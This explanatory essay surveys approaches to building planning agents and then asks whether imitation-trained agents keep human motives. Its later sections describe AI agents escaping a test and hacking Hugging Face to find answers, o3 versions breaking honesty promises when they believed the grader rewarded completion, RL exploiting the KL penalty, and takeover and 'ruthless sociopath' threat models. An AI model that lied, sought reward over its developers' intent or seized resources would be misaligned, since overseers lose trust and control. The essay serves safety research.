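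In another test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long text. Doc-to-LoRA recovered it almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the language model could read only about 8,000 at once. But remembering one number is much easier than remembering an argument. On three sets of questions about long documents, Doc-to-LoRA reached 86%, 48% and 53% of the score the model got by reading as much of each document as would fit.

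The updates can also interfere with what the model already knows. When Charakorn and colleagues turned the sentence "You are a useful assistant" into an update and then asked unrelated questions, the model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in the prompt. Ordinary context distillation scored 0.211, so it did no such damage. The researchers suspect that their network had learned to treat every question as being about the text it had just processed. An agent that made hundreds of updates would need a way to prevent this interference.

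*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated weight updates for a model with 284 billion parameters, 20 times more than in earlier work. With an update, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents, compared with 63.4% without one. This improvement shows that the updated weights stored much of the text, but not that the model could use it to plan. The update generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) helped a model answer questions about documents better than earlier generators did, but the model still did worse than one with the full document in its prompt.

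These methods only partly address Byrnes's linear algebra example. In context distillation and Doc-to-LoRA, the teacher is the same model with the document in its prompt. If that model can't understand a textbook, its answers can't teach the updated model to understand it either. Devine and colleagues instead train their network on the text of the documents themselves. This removes the limit in principle, but predicting a textbook's words is easier than understanding new concepts. Repeated updates may help more, because each could make the next chapter easier to read. *vSFT* (2026) takes a step in this direction with an agent that repeatedly updates its weights in response to a supervisor's written comments.

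### Teams of agents

Several agents can explore different approaches or work on separate parts of a task at the same time. Goedel-Architect, a theorem-proving system, divides a proof into lemmas and gives them to separate agents. Moalla and colleagues compared it with h1, a persistent single agent, on 672 university competition problems, using DeepSeek V4 Flash for both. Goedel-Architect's best result over four runs was 597 solved, at an estimated $1.47 per problem. A single run of h1 solved 598 at $1.08 per problem, so dividing the work among agents gave no advantage over a single agent in this comparison.

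Nexus gives some evidence for teams. On the two problems where its full system was cheaper than the basic agent, it also outperformed independent agents that could call AlphaProof but didn't share sketches. So AlphaProof's help alone doesn't explain the saving, and sharing sketches probably contributed. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran the full system only ten times on each problem.

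A team needs a good way to divide the work, which is a large part of planning. When Nexus failed, it often put the whole difficulty of a theorem into one lemma that restated the theorem. Telling it not to do this didn't help. Dividing the work is easier when a written argument already exists. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated two research papers into Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems, including seven main theorems, but the papers supplied the overall plan.

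Training a team is harder than training one agent, because each agent's actions change what the others face. If a coordinator gives a coder the wrong specification and the coder follows it perfectly, a shared reward penalises both. Only 4 of the 56 main credit methods in Zhang's survey are for multiple agents.

### Goals, search and imitation

| Method | What supplies the goal | What does the search | How much imitation remains |
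|---|---|---|---|
| RL on long tasks | The task and its reward | Trial and error in training, then the model's reasoning | The starting point, which further training can change |
| Search with a checker | A theorem to prove or a score to raise | An outer program, or the model in a loop with the checker | Most of the suggestions, unless training uses the results |
| Predicting results | The user's instructions | A planner that compares predicted states | Suggestions and often predictions too |
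| Lasting memory | The current task, or a goal saved in notes | Nothing new | Most of it, since many updates copy the model's own answers |
| Teams of agents | The user, often through a coordinator | Several agents at once | About as much as in each agent alone |

In ordinary use, people supply the goal with all five methods. Memory could change this more than the other methods could, because an agent that saves a goal in its notes or weights may keep pursuing it after the original task ends. RL can also leave lasting tendencies, such as persistence, that affect how a model pursues any goal it receives.

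A language model can remain as much an imitator as before when developers add search. AlphaEvolve selects programs for their results, but its language model's weights don't change when it makes a discovery. AlphaProof's network also learned from the rewards for its own proofs, so its later suggestions depend less on how people write proofs. Developers who add search therefore also have to decide whether to train the model on what the search finds.

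## How could planning agents be built without imitating people?

A language model with an added search program or memory still starts from a network trained to imitate people. Some researchers want to skip that step and build agents that get their skills from reward, or from planning with a model of the world that the agents learn themselves. DeepMind's game-playing programs showed that this can work, and several current proposals build on them.

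### One cycle of AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which starts with random weights and only the rules of the game. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's result between −1 and +1 (the value). A tree search uses the probabilities to focus on promising moves and the values to judge positions without playing the game to the end.

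Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, and rates the position at 0.1. The search looks at A first, finds a strong reply for the opponent, and spends more of its time on B. Of 800 simulated lines, 200 start with A and 600 with B, so the search's own probabilities π are 25% and 75%. The program picks its move from these, then does the same for the other side. Say the player who moved here goes on to win, so the result z is +1. Training then pushes down this loss:

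$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The value part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, which pushes the estimate up. The policy part is 1.26, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network gave the same probabilities as the search. The last part keeps the weights small. In the next game the search starts from better probabilities and values, so it finds better moves, and those moves become the new targets.

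The policy part of AlphaZero's loss is the same kind of loss used to pretrain language models, except that its targets come from the search instead of from people. AlphaZero imitates its own search, and it improves because the search usually plays better than the network does alone.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its practice games. In a 100-game match, the finished version won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. It also discovered the most common human openings without seeing a human game.

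### Planning without the rules

AlphaZero needs the rules to work out which position follows a move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced, learns a substitute for them:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\ldots,o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s. The function g takes that state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state. The function f gives the policy and value, as in AlphaZero. The search can then look several moves ahead using only predictions.

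In training, MuZero feeds its model five actions from a stretch of its own play and compares the model's predictions with the rewards it received, the results that followed and the moves its search favored. The model's hidden state doesn't have to match the board or the screen, so it can leave out the clouds in a video game if they never affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess), slightly exceeded it in Go, and set records for mean and median scores on 57 Atari games. Planning during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, and Atari scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari. MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, so its policy had apparently learned much of what the search found during training.

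This took a great deal of play. The main Atari version used 20 billion frames, which is over ten years at 60 frames a second. Another version reanalyzed old games with its latest network and used only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days.

### What games provide

Games come with exact rules, or at least a simulator that a program can restart at any time. Feedback is quick and the score is clear. Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. A beginner playing itself wins about as often as it loses, so the results are informative from the start.

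Unlike a game, a company has no rulebook to search, it may take years to succeed or fail, and its owners may disagree about what success is. David Silver and Richard Sutton accept that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulation to open-ended problems. They think that training on human text bridged the gap for a while, but that systems trained this way lack AlphaZero's ability to discover its own strategies.

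### Learning from a stream of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose agents that learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions. Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act through computers and instruments as well as text.

A planning agent built without imitating people would be rewarded for the measured consequences of its actions. For example, if the agent writes a cake recipe, people could bake the cake and report how it tasted. The agent could then find good recipes that an expert would have rejected. Much of today's feedback works more like an expert scoring the recipe after only reading it, which would never teach the agent that an odd-looking recipe tastes good.

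Silver and Sutton suggest letting users choose the goal through a separate network that turns a request and a set of measurements into a single reward. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust this network, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning. The agent would also have a world model, which it might use to predict how the user's sleep and heart rate would change before it recommended a gym. It would correct the model when its predictions were wrong.

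This is still a research programme, and nobody has yet shown a complete agent of this kind. One serious obstacle is that consequences arrive slowly. An AI language tutor rewarded by monthly exams would get 12 results a year from each student, while AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions for each game it learned. Teaching thousands of students at once would provide more results, but it wouldn't make any of them learn faster. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials and other physical experiments can't be rushed, and suggest that this may slow AI self-improvement.

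### An agent that sets its own problems

Sutton's OaK design tries to make long plans manageable by planning in larger steps. OaK stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the station". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists a cycle that the agent repeats throughout its life:

1. It constructs a new feature, some property of its situation that it can detect.
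2. It sets itself the subproblem of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns 1 for reaching a goal in the other. A field between the start and the hallway costs 1 for each step inside it. Getting to the hallway is a natural subproblem, and the agent looks for the option that maximises

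$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-1}R_j + \gamma^{K-1}z(S_K)\right]$$

R is the ordinary reward at each step, K is the number of steps before the option stops, and γ is a discount of 0.99 per step. The term z is the value of the place where the agent stops, including a bonus if that place has the chosen feature. In this example, z is 1 at the hallway. Suppose the direct route takes six steps, four of them in the field, and the route around the field takes nine. The direct route scores about −2.9 and the longer one +0.92, so the agent learns to go around.

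Many earlier methods ignored the ordinary reward when they set subproblems, so they would have taught the agent to take the shortest path through the field. Sutton and colleagues gave a planner accurate models of both options. It found the best route much faster with the option that goes around the field than with single steps alone, but the shortest-path option made it slower than single steps. So subproblems help only if their solutions are likely to belong in a good plan.

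That demonstration used a small grid, and the researchers picked the hallway as the feature. They also ran the stages one after another, while OaK is supposed to run them all at once and keep learning in every part. Each weight in OaK would have its own learning rate, which the agent would also learn. The agent would also have to construct useful new features from its earlier ones, which Sutton considers one of the unsolved problems.

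The other is reliable continual learning. Conventional networks can forget old skills when they learn new ones, or gradually lose the ability to learn. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton, speaking at MIT, gave the lack of reliable continual learning as the main reason he has no large-scale version of OaK to show. But he told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said OaK couldn't be built yet and artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

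### Planning towards an image

Yann LeCun's approach relies less on reward. He left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argues that a system can't be a real agent unless it can foresee the consequences of its actions, and that it should learn to do this by observing the world. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a compact representation of what will happen next rather than every pixel.

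Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small version, with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers z, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and an action. Training has two parts:

$$L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

With the first part alone, the encoder could give every image the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. The SIGReg term prevents this by spreading the representations out in all directions.

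To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal as z_g and looks for actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert^2$$

where ẑ_H is the predicted representation after H steps. It might draw 300 random sequences of actions, predict where each leads, keep the 30 that end closest to the goal, and draw new sequences similar to those. After a few rounds it carries out the first actions of the best plan, looks at the new image and plans again. This is explicit search, and the system has never received a reward or learned to copy an action.

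LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel reached the goal in 68% to 97% of attempts across four simple simulated tasks. *Progress-JEPA* raised the success rate on a task with a robot arm and a cube by 14 percentage points. LeWorldModel needs recorded data that covers the relevant situations, and its prediction errors build up over longer plans.

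Bai (2026), in *LeMario*, found a further problem when he trained his own version on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted the game well and could move Mario to within a few pixels of nearby goals, but it couldn't reliably get him over the first major obstacle towards a distant one. The screen can look more like the goal even when Mario is no closer to reaching it.

The largest test so far comes from Meta. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video, including 6,692 hours of recorded actions, from 12 kinds of robot. They gave a real robot arm one image of the finished task and compared its success with that of two models that learned mainly by copying demonstrations:

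| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Image | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the comparison is loose, because the models had different kinds of goals and different training. They suspect the copying models did badly at lifting because their data contained few instructions containing the word "lift". The planner doesn't depend on such words, but it was much worse at the longest task.

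In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as the researchers used more computation for training. Moving the arm to a position took about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, getting around an obstacle about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target about 10²². Performance on the obstacle task improved steadily with scale only after the researchers trained the models on ten steps of their own predictions instead of two. A curve fitted to the smaller models closely predicted the errors of the largest ones, but it also indicated that the largest were near the limit of what they could learn from the current data and training.

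Other designs suggest that making models larger isn't the only way to improve them. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects, and succeeded on 86.1% of its robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for the earlier V-JEPA 2.1.

Someone still has to supply a picture of the goal, which isn't possible for a goal such as building a successful company. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the picture with a written instruction, which a model turns into a series of intermediate targets. This worked in navigation and manipulation tasks. It is unclear whether models of the physical world can lead to general intelligence. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), says researchers don't yet know what a world model should represent. Sutton thinks most world models are too low-level,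 because a useful model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

### A brain-like agent

Byrnes expects an AI that could answer such questions using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, which he calls "brain-like AGI". It wouldn't simulate neurons, copy a particular brain, or necessarily have human drives. In *Foom & Doom 2* he classifies it as "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning", closer to MuZero than to a language model.

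The model in such a system predicts what will happen. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, and the actor chooses what to do. A standard way to train the last two, which Sutton and colleagues also describe, compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This formula adds the immediate reward R to the step-by-step credit that some developers use on long tasks. V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. If δ is positive, training makes the action more likely and raises the critic's estimate of the earlier situation. With a good world model, the agent can also apply the critic to imagined situations and reject a bad plan before trying it.

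Byrnes thinks people copy what they see others do only if they want the result, and this agent would do the same. What it wants depends on a reward function that programmers write. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem play that role in people, for example by making food rewarding to someone who is hungry.

Nobody has built this agent, and Byrnes says it has yet to be invented. MuZero shows that a learned model, a policy and a value estimate can work together in games. The evidence that something similar could run a company is the human brain, but the brain is good evidence that such an algorithm exists only if Byrnes is right about how brains work. Even then, engineers wouldn't know from this evidence what the algorithm is or how much of it evolution supplied in advance.

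### Is reward enough to learn from?

Byrnes argues that RL gives a language model very little information per token. This seems to be an even bigger problem for an agent trained from scratch. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he guesses that a network with random weights would produce a given difficult proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. If it were rewarded only for correct proofs, it would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts to get its first reward. Pretraining raises the probability to perhaps 0.1%, so the first reward comes after about a thousand attempts.

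Reward alone can't solve such a problem from scratch, but none of these designs has to start with the hardest problem. Self-play produces easy opponents first, and OaK's agent is supposed to invent easy problems for itself, as a baby does with a piece of string. How to find a series of problems that leads from playing with string to doing algebraic geometry is an open question.

Search can also help an agent learn more from each result. AlphaZero gets only one result per game, but its search also gives it target probabilities for the possible moves in every position. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with a method that used neither a model nor search, it learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This advantage depends on having the rules or an accurate model, so it is smallest in the unfamiliar situations where an agent most needs it.

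Most of a planning agent's learning doesn't have to come from reward. For each low-resolution camera image, RoboJEPA predicts 300 patches with 1,664 numbers each, or about half a million numbers, whether or not the robot succeeds at anything. Many of these numbers are predictable from one another or irrelevant to the task, so they carry far less information than their count suggests. But the world model can still learn how objects move before it gets any reward, which is then needed only to indicate which results are good. Barbeau and colleagues cite a system of this general type that learned without human data to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of steps.

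So the objection rules out learning hard tasks from reward alone, but not learning them without imitation. Imitation is still much more efficient, though. Text contains concepts such as interest rates and prime numbers, which people took thousands of years to develop and which thousands of hours of robot video don't teach. An agent that never read anything would have to rediscover them. An agent of Byrnes's kind could read books and treat them as evidence about the world instead of as behaviour to reproduce, but nobody has shown how to do this as efficiently as pretraining does.

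### Would a hybrid still count?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that imitation could give a model reasonable first attempts, which experience could then improve. Sutton rejected this compromise, saying that for prior knowledge to make sense "there has to be a real thing" that it is about. His reply seems weak where a program can check the answer. A guess about a proof is about something real, and language models that start from such guesses have improved a great deal through reinforcement learning.

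A system can learn from human data without imitating people, if imitation means producing what a demonstrator would produce. People operated many of the robots in RoboJEPA's training data, but the model learned the effects of their actions. When it plans, it starts from random actions, so it may choose ones that no operator would have taken.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) relies more on imitation. Its model learns to propose actions like those in its data, then uses its predictions to choose among them. Compared with earlier JEPA planners, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. It also planned 32 times faster. The proposals probably help because random actions seldom include a good one, just as a system learning from reward seldom finds a hard proof by random attempts.

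AlphaProof is harder to classify. It began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated about 100 million more through RL, so people wrote only about 0.1% of the total. That share doesn't measure how much the human proofs mattered, since they may have made its first successes possible. A better test is to remove the human examples and see whether the system still reaches the same level. DeepMind in effect did this in Go, where AlphaZero took eight hours to overtake a version of AlphaGo that had started from human games, so imitation was helpful there but not necessary. Silver and Sutton describe no such test for AlphaProof. For a language model, the test would mean training again without the text it learned to write from.

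## Would an agent built on imitation keep human-like motives?

Much of the disagreement about planning agents is about safety. A language model capable of running a company for years might run it roughly as a person would if it keeps the motives of the people it imitates. If training on outcomes replaces those motives, the model might lie, steal or seize control whenever that helps it reach its goal.

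### No person has taken over the world

The AI researchers Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitators won't wipe out humanity. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so the better the training works, the less likely this outcome becomes.

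The argument covers extinction but not lesser harms. People have committed fraud and seized countries, and a good imitator could do the same. The argument also assumes that the imitation stays accurate in situations no person has faced. Nobody has been able to run a million copies of themselves, for example, so people may have avoided causing extinction partly because they lacked the opportunity.

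Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One comes from Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2008 that predicting people well may require decisions about what to think about. Part of the network might make those decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Control over the world's resources would help with most goals, so that part might try to take over to predict better.

They reply that this inner planner would need a model of what its decisions do. During training, its decisions have affected only the computation behind the next prediction. A model in which they also affect a computer on Earth, and through it the outside world, fits the same history but is more complex. By Occam's razor, the planner should prefer the simpler model, which gives it no reason to try to influence the world. Knowing a lot about Earth doesn't remove the extra complexity, because that knowledge covers the decisions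 the computer actually makes, while a planner also has to work out what would follow from other decisions.

This reply works best for a network that only predicts. Once developers train a model on long tasks with tools, its choices do change files, websites and test results, so describing it as only a predictor no longer fits its training history.

Another objection, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, concerns a predictor powerful enough to weigh very strange explanations of its data. One such explanation is that intelligent beings in another universe are producing the data. These beings might match human behaviour for a long time and then insert a well-timed "mistake" that serves their interests. A predictor that gave this explanation enough weight would repeat the mistake. Christiano claims only that the argument might be correct.

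Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from some range of important worlds, and then find the right place in it. The predictor could use the same range directly and leave out the beings. If describing the beings takes 40 extra bits, a predictor that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit would give the explanation with the beings about a trillionth of the weight of the one without them. This argument depends on whether the beings add to the explanation's length. They might add little if some very simple universe would produce them anyway. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that intelligent beings would bother with a scheme that takes so many resources and whose success they could never verify.

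They do worry about other kinds of AI. Nearly every model in use has been trained with reinforcement learning, so their argument doesn't settle how those models will behave.

### Ruthless by default

Byrnes agrees that imitators aren't ruthless by default, because the people they imitate mostly aren't. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that RL and planning differ from imitation because they search for whatever scores highest. They turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a search for the surest way to make the person happy, which could include drugging them by force, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He says people who built RL agents before language models became dominant will recognise this from experience. People pursue outcomes too, but evolution gave them social instincts, and he thinks nobody knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

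His claim that pretraining's influence would "get diluted away" applies to models that learn for centuries in a sealed box, not to today's training runs. He thinks RL has contributed little to current models, which fits the fact that they mostly aren't ruthless.

How far dilution goes depends on which motives earn more reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In a simple form it is

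$$\Delta p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)}{\bar r}$$

Here p is the share of attempts that show some trait, z is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, r is the attempt's reward, and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 involves ruthless reasoning, and ruthless attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the odds of a ruthless attempt grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and half of all attempts are ruthless after about 38 rounds. If both kinds succeed equally often, the ruthless share stays the same. If a checker catches enough ruthless attempts to lower their success rate to 40%, ruthless attempts become rarer.

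The paper first tested this on a very small policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the researchers varied whether an unrelated trait was more common among good or bad actions. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones. It could not spread if it didn't appear in any attempt.

RL doesn't necessarily weaken the motives a model learned from imitation, and its effect depends partly on the model's starting point. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" process, in which RL amplifies what a model already tends to do. Developers could therefore protect good motives by making them common before RL begins. Byrnes's concern still applies if the tasks are varied enough that some dishonest method eventually scores higher than honest work.

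### A penalty for straying

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the KL penalty may not restrain an advanced agent, even though it seems to defend directly against dilution by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point. Hutter is also an author, so two people who defend imitators are warning about what RL can do with an imitator.

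The difficulty is that the penalty compares the agent with a prediction of people, not with the people themselves. Suppose a trusted person would never take some action. A careful predictor in an unfamiliar situation can't be sure of this, so it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always takes the action then pays a penalty of

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 6.9 \text{ nats}$$

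where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Measured against the real person, who has a probability of zero, the penalty would be infinite. If people simply sampled from the predictor, they would see the action once in a thousand tries. RL seeks it out if it earns a high reward.

The agent also incurs most of the penalty only once. Suppose it starts giving empty replies. The predictor gives the first one a probability of 1%, which adds a penalty of 4.6 nats. It then gives a second empty reply a probability of about 50%, which adds 0.7 nats. After several empty replies, the probability of another is close to 100%, so continuing adds almost no penalty.

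Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an ideal predictor, which considers every possible program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Take any goal U and any kind of event E that has not happened before. Once E happens, some policy achieves almost the highest value the predictor considers possible, with a total penalty, in bits, of at most

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d$$

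K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes x, and d is a small constant. The number c combines the value the agent aims for with the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far. The limit is most worrying if c has a short description, but K(c) is hard to estimate.

The theorem holds because any program that explains how people have behaved so far can be extended with an instruction to pursue U once E happens. The extended program makes the same predictions as the original until E, so no earlier data can favor the original over it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the predictor must give the extended program at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. An agent that behaves as the extended program predicts therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 20 bits, however long it runs.

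More data helps very little because it rules out only events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which an agent based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher and the original Mixtral played the student. The agent received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation, which it could not exceed however much reward was available.

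With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which the program scored as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly establish this silence. GPT-3.5 rated the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

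With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the predictor expects in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering students with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. The penalty therefore let the agent behave less like a person than one would expect from the budget.

The experiment produced a silent teacher, which is harmless, and used Mixtral, which is far from an ideal predictor. It also didn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple. It supports the narrower conclusion that RL can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. Developers don't always rely on the penalty, and DeepSeek used a very weak one for R1.

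Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation gives it. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 10%, 1% and zero, the cautious predictor gives it zero. When the explanations disagree, the predictor's probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Under the right conditions, a penalty based on this predictor is at least as strict as one based on the real person. But nobody knows how to compute the predictor for a large model, and having to ask for help would make the agent less useful.

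### Planning in some contexts but not others

An agent might keep human-like limits without a penalty if it plans only in certain ways. Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss this idea, "context-dependent consequentialism", in an unfinished online dialogue. They imagine an AI that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project, which requires setting objectives, testing ideas and revising plans. The AI may also know how to break into a server and take more GPUs, the chips used for such research, and they disagree about whether it would try.

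mattmacdermott thinks it might not. An AI that learned from human researchers could combine their habits in new ways, and if stealing GPUs wasn't among those habits, it might never consider doing so. This differs from a planner with a rule against theft, which would consider stealing and then reject it. An AI could also plan in one area and not in another. It might search many moves ahead in chess but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

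Gillen answers that research breaks down such boundaries. Researchers constantly notice that they lack some knowledge, find it and use it in new plans. An AI that makes real discoveries must have learned to do this in thousands of contexts, so it would be strange if the habit stopped when the missing resource was a GPU. Gillen also claims that any truly new six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than stealing GPUs does. mattmacdermott had no refutation, though both accepted that they had no precise way to measure how different two things are.

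InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. This supports Gillen's view that capable agents will find such routes. However, the test was about cybersecurity, so hacking was already part of the context. A similar break-in during a biology project would be much stronger evidence.

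Developers can also train a character deliberately. OpenAI reported that RL that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic situations improved behaviour on many other tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated this on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 steps of GRPO with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. The model improved in areas outside its training and became harder to push into a bad persona. Results on other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

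RL can strengthen good traits as well as weaken them. According to a comment under *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, rewarding outcomes favours reasoning that achieves them, but a reward can also depend on the means a model used. Someone or something then has to judge those means, and the model may learn to please the judge instead of acquiring the trait.

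### Siding with the grader

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. A model that tries to get a high score from its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about their graders to tell these two kinds of model apart.

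The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned each on a different set of invented documents, then compared their behaviour. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing tasks at all costs. The researchers didn't put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test.

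They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
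|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. It was also more honest than the earlier version when it believed the grader would reward honesty. Someone who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that RL had improved its character.

The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content. Højmark and colleagues told models that the grader and the users preferred different coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers. This suggests that RL had made the models more sensitive to graders specifically,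 rather than to instructions in the documents generally.

A separate experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for the cheating one.

These results are good evidence that RL can make a model seek reward, but not that it always does. Released models also get safety training, which was not part of this run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo may have had too little RL to show it. But the result counts against the idea that any amount of RLVR produces the effect.

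Seeking reward also differs somewhat from the ruthlessness Byrnes describes, because a model may try to please the grader on each task and have no plans beyond that task. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish such a model from one that pleases graders to protect a longer-term aim, because both would change their behaviour in the same way.

### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

A habit that works in one training environment may be useless in another, but working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, models mathematically why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

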